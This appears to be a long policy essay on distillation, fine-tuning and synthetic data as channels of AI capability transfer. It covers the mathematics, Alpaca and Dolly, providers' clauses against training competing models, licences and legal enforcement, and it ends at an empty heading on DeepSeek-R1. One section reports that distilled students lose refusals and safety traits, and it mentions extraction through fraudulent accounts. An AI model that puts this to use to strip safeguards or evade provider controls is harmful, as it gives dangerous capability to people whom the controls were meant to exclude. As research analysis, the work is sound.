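# Research norms for distillation, fine-tuning services and synthetic data as channels of AI capability transfer

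## How routine training methods carry capability from one model to another

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The teacher is usually the stronger model. Synthetic data is training data generated by a model rather than collected from people or from measurements of the world, as older datasets were. Fine-tuning takes a trained model and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A fine-tuning service lets customers train a version of a provider's model on their own data, through the provider's interface.

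Developers use all of these methods every day, mostly on their own models. Each can also produce capability transfer, meaning that one model becomes more capable through access to another. The gain can reach people whom the original developer, or a government, did not want to have it. Toner (2026) recounted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that leading US companies accused Chinese firms in 2026 of distilling their models in breach of contract. What the student model gains from the teacher model depends on the mathematics of training and on how much of the teacher the student's developer can see.

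### What a teacher adds to the right answer

Ordinary training shows an image classifier images with their correct labels and raises the probability it gives to those labels. This treats all wrong labels as equally bad, a weakness that Quanta Magazine says Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out to fix at Google. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), they pointed out that a trained model's probabilities for wrong answers hold useful information. Given a photo of a BMW, a model assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but still many times more than it assigns to "carrot". Those ratios show how the model generalises, and the correct label alone doesn't include them.

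Their method makes the student match the teacher's probabilities as well as the label. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, write the standard loss (the number that training tries to make small) as a sum of two terms. With a scaling factor that Hinton and colleagues recommend, it looks like this:

$$L = -\log p_S(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda\,\tau^2 \sum_k p_T^{\tau}(k \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T^{\tau}(k \mid x)}{p_S^{\tau}(k \mid x)}$$

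Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct label, $k$ runs over the possible answers, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student gives the correct label a high probability. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the teacher's probabilities relative to the label.

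The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature. A model first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each answer and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p^{\tau}(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, making differences between very unlikely answers large enough to affect training. It also reduces the teacher's influence on the student by a factor of about $\tau^2$, which the $\tau^2$ in the loss compensates for. The label term always uses a temperature of 1, as does the student once trained.

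Suppose two students are asked "What is the capital of Australia?" with three options, and both give the right answer a probability of 0.80. All figures are at a temperature of 1.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Lima | Label term | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Student B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The two students score the same on the label alone. But student B is clearly wrong to rank Lima above Sydney as a plausible capital of Australia, and only the KL term captures this error. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the teacher's row to 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10, which makes the gap between Sydney and Lima easier to learn from.

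Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the 146-error network had no protection against overfitting. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one number, the network's bias term for the digit 3, using the test set to choose its value, the network correctly identified 98.6% of the test 3s.

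The gains from distillation may not all come from the teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that random controls often matched or beat the accuracy gains attributed to distillation, and that the teacher's mistakes transferred disproportionately. The review by Fang and colleagues also acknowledges that part of the benefit is simply smoothing, which stops a student from becoming overconfident. Smoothing could explain some of the drop from 146 errors to 74, but it seems unlikely to explain how a network recognised a digit that was missing from its training data.

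### When the student's developer sees only text

A language model does the same kind of sorting over and over. It picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a large vocabulary, adds it to the text, and picks again. A developer who holds the teacher can match its probabilities at every one of those steps. An outsider who queries the teacher through an API, the interface through which software calls a model, often gets nothing but the finished text. The loss then has only one term, which Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, set out in essentially this form:

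$$L = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p_S\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Each $y_i$ is an answer the teacher wrote to the prompt $x_i$, and $t$ indexes its tokens. The student learns to give each token of the teacher's answers a high probability, as it would with text from a person. The teacher's answers are used in place of correct labels, so the student is also trained to reproduce their mistakes.

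The method goes back to machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and trained the student on those translations. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) describes the last step as training on a synthetic dataset. When a developer trains a student on text generated by a teacher, "distillation" and "training on synthetic data" refer to the same activity. Toner told the Senate committee that producing such data is now a common use of distillation.

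How much does the outsider lose by seeing only text? In the Australian example, one answer from the teacher will probably be "Canberra", which adds nothing to the label. But somebody who asks a hundred times will get "Sydney" about 18 times and "Lima" about twice, and can read the teacher's probabilities off the counts. There is an identity behind this, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives. Writing $q$ for the teacher's distribution and $p$ for the student's:

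$$H(q, p) = H(q) + D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The left side is the cross-entropy that text-only training minimises, averaged over the teacher's answers. The student can't change $H(q)$, which depends only on the teacher, so minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence.

Training on text and training on probabilities aim the student at the same target, but text is noisier. "Lima" might easily never appear in a hundred draws. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and nobody samples enough of them to count frequencies. Kim and Rush's simplest version kept only the teacher's most likely output, which discards the rest of the distribution.

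### What each form of access makes possible

A developer can train a model using only the text that another model, the teacher, produces. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, says these datasets usually contain around a million prompts with good answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that finding the prompts is often the hardest part. He thinks teacher text helps most when a developer moves into a new field where the teacher is far ahead, and that the developer still has to generate and filter more data afterwards, then run extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded.

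An outsider can also use the teacher's text in less obvious ways. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists removing errors from a dataset and grading another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that the strongest models do much of that grading, because it is messy and too expensive.

Token probabilities reveal more per query than text does. One call returns something like the whole top row of the table above, while text gives a single draw from it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers used to share these probabilities freely, but many have since restricted them because they make copying easier. OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response* still lists them as an optional output, but not every model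 provides them. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying they are unavailable for reasoning models.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Traces let a student model practise breaking a problem down, which a final answer alone doesn't show. Ma and colleagues provide some evidence of how heavily students rely on them. When they rewrote a teacher's traces to make them worse for training but kept the final answers correct, student accuracy on maths problems fell by as much as 61%. Because the rewritten traces were designed to harm training, this doesn't show how a student would perform without traces. Even unaltered traces are imperfect teaching material. Fang and colleagues describe them as noisy and sometimes verbose, so a student can end up copying the style of the reasoning more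 than its substance. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic both show users summaries of their models' reasoning and withhold the raw text.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own computers, and the customer then queries the altered model without receiving a copy. An insurer with a few thousand well-written claims letters could get a version of a leading model that writes in the same way, for far less than the cost of building such a model. The customer's data steers capability the provider's model already has. It also gives the customer some influence over the model's other behavior, including its tendency to refuse certain requests.

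Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a copy of them is a copy of the model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the provider's supervision, see every probability it outputs, train it further, and use its internal activity as a training signal for a student. Distillation gives much less. Toner stresses that it cannot be used to steal a model wholesale. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, and in April 2026 she thought it was unclear from public information how much it had helped Chinese companies.

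Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Someone who can't get a closed model's weights can therefore often download those of a model not far behind it.

### Why developers do this to their own models

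The oldest reason for distillation is that large models are expensive to run, so a company trains a smaller one to imitate its best model. Toner notes that Google's Gemini Flash models are distilled from larger Gemini models. Developers now also use distillation in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2026), in *Distilled Pretraining*, name the Llama 3.2 and Gemma families as examples.

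A newer use of distillation is to merge specialist models. When developers use reinforcement learning to train one model on successive subjects, such as maths and then code, the later training tends to weaken the earlier skill. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the workaround that most leading labs settled on this year. They train a separate expert for each field and distil all the experts into one student. The student writes its own answers, and the experts score every token. DeepSeek-V4 was trained this way, as was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had more than ten teachers. The teachers are usually the same size as the student, but each is better at one thing. GLM-5's developers also used an earlier version of the same model as a teacher, to recover skills that had weakened during training.

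Distillation is appealing largely because the teacher model gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one number for a whole attempt. The "Qwen3 Technical Report" describes better results from distillation than from reinforcement learning, at about a tenth of the computing time.

Developers use synthetic data because the internet contains a finite amount of training data. According to CNAS, they increasingly prompt their current models to write tasks and scenarios for training the next generation. Academics also distil commercial models as a normal part of research, and Toner says most people regard that as legitimate so long as the result isn't a commercial competitor.

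### Why abilities can pass on without the safeguards

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. Filters and monitoring usually run outside the model, on the provider's computers, so a student model can't learn them from the model's answers. Refusals come from the model itself, and a student could learn them from examples, but a dataset of answers to maths and coding questions will contain hardly any. A student trained for a specialist field can also fail to learn refusals by accident. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) starts from the case of a student that trains only on a medical model's harmless answers, with no examples of refusals.

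*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, treats the main danger as a malicious actor copying a model's core abilities without its safety measures. *DART* (2026) provides some experimental support, reporting that a student model picked up its teacher's reasoning ability without the unstated constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe.

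Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless instructions to distill larger safety-trained models into smaller ones that also had safety training. The students became more useful but less safe. The Llama student's compliance rate rose from 12% to 40% on one set of harmful requests, and the Gemma student's rose from 16% to 51% on another.

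Not all of this is due to distillation. Fine-tuning the Gemma student on the same data without a teacher raised its rate to 53%, so the cause there seems to be further training in general. For Llama, distillation was worse than fine-tuning without a teacher, at 40% against 23%. Formatting also mattered. When the researchers removed the special markers that identify the speaker in a chat, Gemma's rate rose only to 19%. Developers who want the student to refuse can include refusals in the training data, so the loss of safeguards is not inevitable. Someone still has to check whether the safeguards survive, however, and *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes that evaluations of distilled models measure task ability and not safety traits, even though a teacher can pass on hidden traits through unrelated text.

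### Dual use and five kinds of rule

The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation dual-use, meaning that it has both ordinary beneficial uses and seriously harmful ones. The loss in the formulas above does not depend on who owns the teacher, whether the owner agreed, or what the student is for, so a company shrinking its own model and a rival copying it from outside can run the same code on the same kind of data. The forum acknowledges that every extraction technique in its brief also has benign uses, which makes detection hard. Lawmakers face the same difficulty, and the Center for Data Innovation warns that careless drafting could make standard academic benchmarking a crime.

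A rule about distillation therefore has to pick some fact other than the arithmetic, or else cover everyone who does the arithmetic. There are five main options:

- A method-based rule applies to anyone who uses a named technique, whatever the reason. An example would be a law that requires every developer to register any model it trains by distillation, including a small copy of its own large one.
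- An intent-based rule turns on the purpose. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that what separates an attack from legitimate use is the intent to extract capabilities against the provider's terms.
- A permission-based rule turns on whether the model's owner consented. A provider's terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs work this way.
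- A conduct-based rule targets what people do along the way, such as opening accounts under false names or evasion of a provider's limits on access.
- An outcome-based rule looks at the finished student. It might apply once a model passes a set score on a test of hacking skill, however the model got there.

Real definitions tend to mix these. IAPS's definition combines intent with permission. CNAS combines unauthorised access, which can include fake credentials, with whether the new model serves a foreign adversary. H.R. 8283, a US bill that a House committee passed unanimously in April 2026, uses the legal term "model extraction attack" for the unauthorised distillation of a closed model, and focuses on such attacks by foreign "entities of concern".

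## The contract clause against training competing models, from Stanford Alpaca to current terms

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply an outsider could distil a commercial language model. They started with LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had recently released to researchers. To teach it to follow instructions, they bought thousands of instructions with good answers through OpenAI's API.

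The team showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 examples from a set of 175 human-written instruction-and-answer pairs and prompted it to write more in the same style. This produced 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for less than $500, or about a cent each. Training LLaMA on them took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

Five students on the team then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. That is a strong result for $600, but it doesn't mean the team had copied everything the teacher could do, because the test covered everyday requests such as emails and social media posts, where fluent writing matters a lot. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca seemed prone to making things up, even compared with its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of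 Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

The team said it restricted Alpaca to academic research because Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use only, OpenAI's terms forbade developing models that compete with OpenAI, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. Stanford released the 52,000 examples under a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use. The public demo later came down because of hosting costs and weak content filters, and the team did not mention OpenAI's terms as a reason.

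The research-only label satisfies OpenAI's clause if a non-commercial model doesn't count as competing. That is a reasonable reading, though a free model can take users from a paid one. OpenAI doesn't appear to have taken any action against Stanford.

Databricks, a data software company, could not use the same solution because it wanted a model that businesses could use. Its first Dolly model cost less than $30 to train, according to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), but it used Stanford's examples, so it had the same problem. Two weeks later the company released Dolly 2.0, a 12-billion-parameter model built on EleutherAI's open Pythia family and trained on examples written by people. Willison reports in *Free Dolly* that Databricks recruited 5,000 employees to help write 15,000 pairs of requests and responses, and released the pairs under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial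 use.

Avoiding the clause took Databricks a lot of staff time. If each of the dataset's 15,000 examples took ten minutes to write, which is only a guess, staff spent 2,500 hours on it, more than a year's work for one person. Generating the same number of examples with OpenAI's model would have cost about $150 at Alpaca's prices. Databricks stated on the model's information page that the resulting model, Dolly 2.0, was not state of the art, though it followed instructions surprisingly well.

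### What the providers forbid now

OpenAI has kept the clause, and its main competitors have similar ones. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT, while a separate services agreement covers businesses and developers who use the API. Anthropic makes the same division between its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and its *Commercial Terms of Service*. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting image generators from distillation, lists Google's Gemini, Midjourney and Stability AI among the services whose terms prohibit training competing models.

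Developers of open-weight models instead use licences, which apply to anyone who downloads the weights. The table compares the terms by type of rule.

| Terms and date | What the company restricts | Test | Exceptions | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals, 1 January 2026 | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Competition | None listed | The account holder |
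| OpenAI, businesses, May 2025 version | Using output for "models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Competition | In-house classifiers; fine-tuning on OpenAI's platform | The customer, who must also stop its users from doing it |
| Anthropic, individuals, 8 October 2025 | "develop any products or services that compete with our Services" | Competition | None listed | The account holder, who also may not help others do it |
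| Anthropic, businesses, 17 June 2025 | "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Competition, with permission as a way out | Anthropic's express approval; its own fine-tuning services | The customer, who also may not support others |
| Google Gemini, as Wang and colleagues described it in 2026 | Training competing models | Competition | None described | Users of the service |
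| Meta's Llama 4 licence, 5 April 2025 | Distributing a model trained on Llama's outputs, unless its name begins with "Llama" | Method, plus distribution | Models the developer keeps private | Whoever accepts the licence |
| DeepSeek-R1, MIT licence, January 2025 | No restriction on distillation | None | Not needed | No one |
| Alibaba's Qwen3, Apache 2.0 licence, April 2025 | No restriction on distillation | None | Not needed | No one |

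ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' terms, shows that OpenAI replaced its May 2025 business agreement with one effective from 1 January 2026. The wording of the ban on training competing models has barely changed since OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023). The date for Anthropic's business terms comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

All the closed providers in the table chose competition as the main test of whether customers may train on their models' outputs. An outright ban on distillation would also have caught many paying customers who are no threat to them, such as a hospital that uses a commercial model's answers to train a small model for sorting its own letters.

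### When a model competes

These agreements do not define "compete", and the word covers more each year. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's current business agreement covers a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians. A start-up that trained a medical model on OpenAI outputs in 2023 could reasonably have said that OpenAI had no medical product. A start-up doing the same today, with the same method and purpose, would have a harder time arguing that it does not compete, because OpenAI has since entered its market.

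Anthropic's clause is broader than OpenAI's because it covers competing products and services as well as models. For example, it would apply to a company that used Claude to write ordinary software for a coding assistant that competes with Anthropic's own, even if the company trained no model on Claude's outputs. OpenAI's clause, which covers only models, would not apply to the equivalent use of ChatGPT.

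Anthropic's wording for individuals is also ambiguous. After the ban on competing products, Anthropic adds that this includes using the service "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". This could mean that the ban covers only models that compete with Anthropic's. But the word "any" suggests a stricter reading, in which Anthropic counts every model as a competitor, including a bird-recognition model that a student trains for homework.

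Anthropic's customer help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, doesn't settle this because it gives two different rules. The first prohibits customers from using Anthropic's services to train or develop AI models without written permission. The second, further down the page, allows them to use Claude's outputs to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's own. The homework project breaks the first rule but complies with the second.

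The newest version of Anthropic's usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, may have the same ambiguity. A machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* first describes a ban on training "other" models without authorisation, then a ban on training "competing" ones. No person checked the summary, so it is weak evidence about the policy itself. Still, a customer who wants to be safe should probably ask Anthropic for written permission.

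OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers lists more clearly what they may do. It lets them train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. An insurer could have an OpenAI model label 100,000 letters as fire, flood or theft claims, then train a small classifier on the labels and run it in its own offices. Selling the classifier to other insurers would fall outside the exception, but it would breach the agreement only if the classifier also competed with something OpenAI offers.

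Neither company lists an exception for academic research. A team repeating Alpaca today would have to ask for permission first or rely on the Stanford team's argument that a research model isn't a competitor.

Other clauses can also cover distillation. OpenAI forbids individuals to extract outputs automatically or get around rate limits, whatever they do with the results. These rules would apply to an academic who wrote a script to collect 50,000 ChatGPT answers through an ordinary account. The business agreement bans reverse engineering, which OpenAI defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". It doesn't explain how an extraction attack differs from asking many questions and training on the answers. If OpenAI read this definition broadly, it could object to distillation even by a customer who doesn't compete with anyone.

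### Why providers want the clause

Anthropic gives a safety reason and a business reason for the clause. It says that models trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safety measures, and that it can't monitor how people use those models. It also says that customers who train competitors are using Anthropic's infrastructure and investment against it.

The clause fits its business reason well but its safety reason badly. A medical model trained without any examples of refusals, like the one in the previous section, could be dangerous without competing with anyone, and Anthropic would allow it under the competition test. A competitor that trained a model on Claude's answers would be in breach even if it then added excellent safeguards. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out this mismatch, and many also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for training on other people's writing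 without asking.

The hypocrisy charge has some force as a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't determine whether the clause is legally valid. The clause's focus on competition matters more for this subject. If the aim is to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a rule about competition will miss some transfers of those capabilities and prohibit some training that poses no such risk.

### Licences for open-weight models

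Meta's earlier rule was much stricter than the current one in the table. Its Llama 2 licence of July 2023 forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. This was close to a pure method-based rule, since it applied equally to a hospital and a direct rival. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Developers may now train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute the resulting model, its name must start with "Llama".

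Developers don't always follow even the requirement to begin a model's name with "Llama". In January 2025 DeepSeek trained one of Meta's Llama models on text from its own R1 model and released it as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Meta doesn't appear to have objected publicly.

DeepSeek released R1 itself under the permissive MIT licence and said that users could distil it to train other models. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its September 2024 licence for the largest Qwen2.5 model had required anyone who distributed a model trained on Qwen's outputs to display a credit to Qwen.

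Developers can therefore use a teacher model without a non-compete clause. As the previous section noted, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. The clause in the closed providers' terms protects that lead and whatever the closed models do better. It can't stop anyone from getting the general ability to follow instructions, which the Alpaca project got for $600 in 2023.

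### Distillation that providers sell

Providers let customers distil their models as long as the student model stays on the provider's platform. OpenAI launched a product for this, Model Distillation, in October 2024. The customer sends prompts to a large OpenAI model with storage switched on, and OpenAI saves each prompt with its answer. The customer picks out the good pairs, and OpenAI fine-tunes a smaller model on them. The customer can then test the smaller model against the large one and, if the results are close enough, switch to it and pay less per query.

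Amazon announced a similar service that December on Bedrock, its platform for renting models from several companies. The teacher and student models had to come from the same developer, so customers could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to train the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, but not to train one of Meta's models.

The training is the same as Alpaca's, but the provider holds the student model afterwards. Customers never receive the student's weights, so they can't run the model elsewhere or sell copies. The provider keeps its filters and monitoring in place and earns money from both models.

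The contracts make specific exceptions for fine-tuning the provider's own models. OpenAI lets customers use outputs to fine-tune or customise the models it offers for that purpose. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who use its fine-tuning services don't break the ban on training, so long as the training is "solely for Customer's use of the Fine-Tuning Services". A company could therefore upload Claude's answers to fine-tune Claude, but it would need to consider the competition clause if it used the same file to train a Qwen model it had downloaded.

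These products address Anthropic's safety concern better than the competition clause does, because the provider can still see what the student model is doing. They also lock in the customer, who has to start again if the provider raises its prices or retires the small model.

### What a provider could win in a dispute

The simplest legal claim against a customer who breaks the clause is breach of contract. Someone at the customer's company accepted the terms, OpenAI or Anthropic supplied the service, and the customer used it in a way the terms prohibited. If the customer signed up under its real name, the agreement should not be hard to prove. The provider would still have to show that the customer trained a model on the outputs and that this model competes with the provider.

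Anthropic's business terms limit each side's liability for damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. The limit has an exception for certain claims brought by third parties, but none for a customer who trains a competing model. If a rival spent $200,000 on Claude in a year and distilled a model that took $50 million of business from Anthropic, the contract would cap Anthropic's damages at $200,000. The cap applies only as far as the law permits, and Anthropic might get around it by proving fraud. But on an ordinary contract claim, Anthropic would probably not recover even its legal costs.

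OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects the company better. A customer who breaks the ban on training competing models can owe lost profits, and the liability cap, based on 12 months of fees, does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberate distillation by a competitor probably counts as wilful misconduct. If it didn't, the cap would be very low for a project like Alpaca, which spent less than $500 on data from OpenAI.

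Individual subscribers have less protection than companies. Anthropic caps its liability to subscribers but does not cap their liability to Anthropic, and it requires them to cover its losses from any breach.

Both companies can also ask for an order to stop the conduct. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, with an exception for court orders against unauthorised use or abuse of its services. Anthropic also requires arbitration but lets either side seek such orders. An order could stop further queries, and perhaps the sale of the student model, but it couldn't do much about an open-weight student that thousands of people had already downloaded. Because arbitration is private, a dispute over the clause could end without a ruling that others can rely on.

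No provider appears to have sued anyone for distillation under these terms. Providers instead enforce the clause by cutting off access. Anthropic can suspend a business customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rule, without first proving it. Anthropic's usage policy also lets it warn or throttle a user it suspects of a violation.

In the best-known suspension, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API in August 2025 under the competition rules in its terms, according to the unsigned page *Anthropic ToS Changes 2025*. WIRED reported that Anthropic objected to OpenAI staff using its coding tools and that it intended to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety tests. No one publicly accused OpenAI of training a model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic relied on the broader part of its clause, which covers competing products.

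*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. It lists better detection, information sharing, tighter account checks and technical countermeasures as responses, but not a lawsuit. Suing would have meant pursuing companies in China over accounts that Anthropic described as fraudulent and often run through resellers.

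### Who owns the outputs

Providers would have a stronger claim if they owned their models' outputs, because copyright applies even to people who never agreed to a contract. But OpenAI tells users that they own their output and assigns them any rights OpenAI has in it, and Anthropic does much the same.

There may be no copyright in a model's output to assign. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided in March 2025, a US federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. The applicant in that case credited a picture entirely to a machine, so the ruling leaves room for copyright in text that a person has substantially shaped. The 52,000 Alpaca answers would probably not meet that standard, since a model wrote them in bulk from automated prompts.

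Anthropic assigns its rights in the outputs "subject to" the customer's compliance with the terms, so a customer who breaks the terms arguably never receives those rights. This might help Anthropic, but it assigns only whatever rights it has, "if any". If a court decided that there was no copyright in the text, Anthropic would have no copyright to withhold.

The promise of ownership doesn't void the ban, though some Hacker News commenters thought it must because owners can do what they like with their property. People can own something and still promise not to use it in a certain way, as a homeowner does when agreeing with a neighbour not to build a second storey. The provider's main problem is that a promise like this binds only the person or company that made it.

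### People who only downloaded the data

Stanford posted Alpaca's 52,000 examples online. Anyone could download them and train a model on them without opening an OpenAI account or reading OpenAI's terms. OpenAI would have no breach-of-contract claim against someone who did this, because they would have no contract with OpenAI.

US courts have dealt with a similar situation. ProCD compiled telephone listings from more than 3,000 directories and sold them on discs with a licence that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. In 1996 a federal appeals court enforced the licence against him, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. Judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion added that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy of the disc in the street, because that person had agreed to nothing.

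Downloading the Alpaca dataset probably doesn't bind a company to OpenAI's terms, but Stanford attached its own non-commercial licence. That licence depends on copyright, which may not cover the model-generated text. Stanford may have some protection for the way it selected and arranged the examples, and for the parts that people wrote. A company that trained a commercial model on the dataset would therefore be taking a legal risk, mainly because of Stanford's licence rather than OpenAI's terms.

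Anthropic also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. This clearly covers a customer who collects a million answers on a rival's behalf, and the rival might also be liable for persuading the customer to break the contract. The wording leaves open whether a researcher "supports" a competitor by publishing a dataset that the competitor later finds. Several commenters on Hacker News thought that publishing without encouraging anyone would be allowed, while others suspected it might count as support.

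The problem is worse because programmers now publish a great deal of code that Claude wrote. If OpenAI trains on public code, it will train on some of Claude's outputs whether it means to or not. Hacker News commenters wondered whether Anthropic would sue over that, which seems unlikely because Anthropic presumably trains on plenty of text from ChatGPT.

### What legal scholars and courts say about the ban itself

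The most detailed academic criticism is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford. They observed that people violate these terms all the time, and that although developers had suspended accounts, none had sought damages or a court order. They suspect this is because copyright largely doesn't protect model weights or outputs, so it isn't obvious that the developer has anything to license. Laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks offer limited help. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less likely to enforce the clauses against competition than those against harmful use.

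Part of their argument concerns pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In the US, copyright is federal law, while contract law is state law. A court may therefore refuse to enforce a contract that gives a company something very like copyright over material that copyright does not protect.

In May 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit that X, the social network, had brought against Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts in breach of X's terms. The judge reasoned that X was trying to set up a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. AI outputs are similar in that OpenAI and Anthropic also give ownership of them to their users.

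The parallel is imperfect because Bright Data collected public posts, while anyone distilling Claude has to use a service that Anthropic provides under an agreement. This makes the case more like ProCD's, and Easterbrook's reasoning there is the best answer to Henderson and Lemley. He held that a contract, unlike copyright, affects only the parties to it. On this view OpenAI is restricting one use of a service it sells, not claiming control over a body of text, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Courts in different parts of the US disagree about how far this reasoning goes.

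The clause can also be challenged under competition law. California law governs both companies' standard US terms, and it voids contracts that stop people from carrying on a lawful business. For agreements between companies, however, the state's supreme court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that judges must weigh a restriction's harm to competition against its benefits. OpenAI could argue that its customers remain free to build rival models from other data, and that nobody would spend billions of dollars on training if competitors could copy the results for a few hundred. A customer could reply that the leading closed providers all impose the same ban, so no teacher model of that quality is available without it. The permissive licences for DeepSeek and Qwen models weaken that reply, but it still has some force if the best models all come with the clause.

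Henderson and Lemley concede that developers would lose a tool against harmful uses if courts refused to enforce their terms. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses are harmful and ban those directly. Some lawmakers have instead made the owner's permission part of a federal test, as in H.R. 8283.

The clause has affected what some organizations do, even without a court victory. Stanford limited what others could do with Alpaca, and Databricks had its own employees write about 15,000 examples by hand. Both had reputational and legal risks to consider. The clause is least effective against companies that open accounts under false names, which have already decided to ignore the contract and are the ones providers most want to stop. Wang and colleagues note that such terms do not technically prevent distillation, and propose altering a service's outputs so that a student model learns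 less from them.

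## DeepSeek-R1 and what papers disclose about their teachers

The Alpaca team announced which model had written its training data. Readers usually depend on developers for this information, because it is hard to tell from a finished model whose text it was trained on. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025 and explained in some detail how it had used its own models as teachers. The web text used to train R1's base model included answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek disclosed much less about that text.

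DeepSeek first described R1 in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), with a long supplement and a file of the exchanges with referees. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Given this review and documentation, the *Nature* paper should be at least as open about R1's teachers as any other paper about a leading model.

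### How DeepSeek made 800,000 examples

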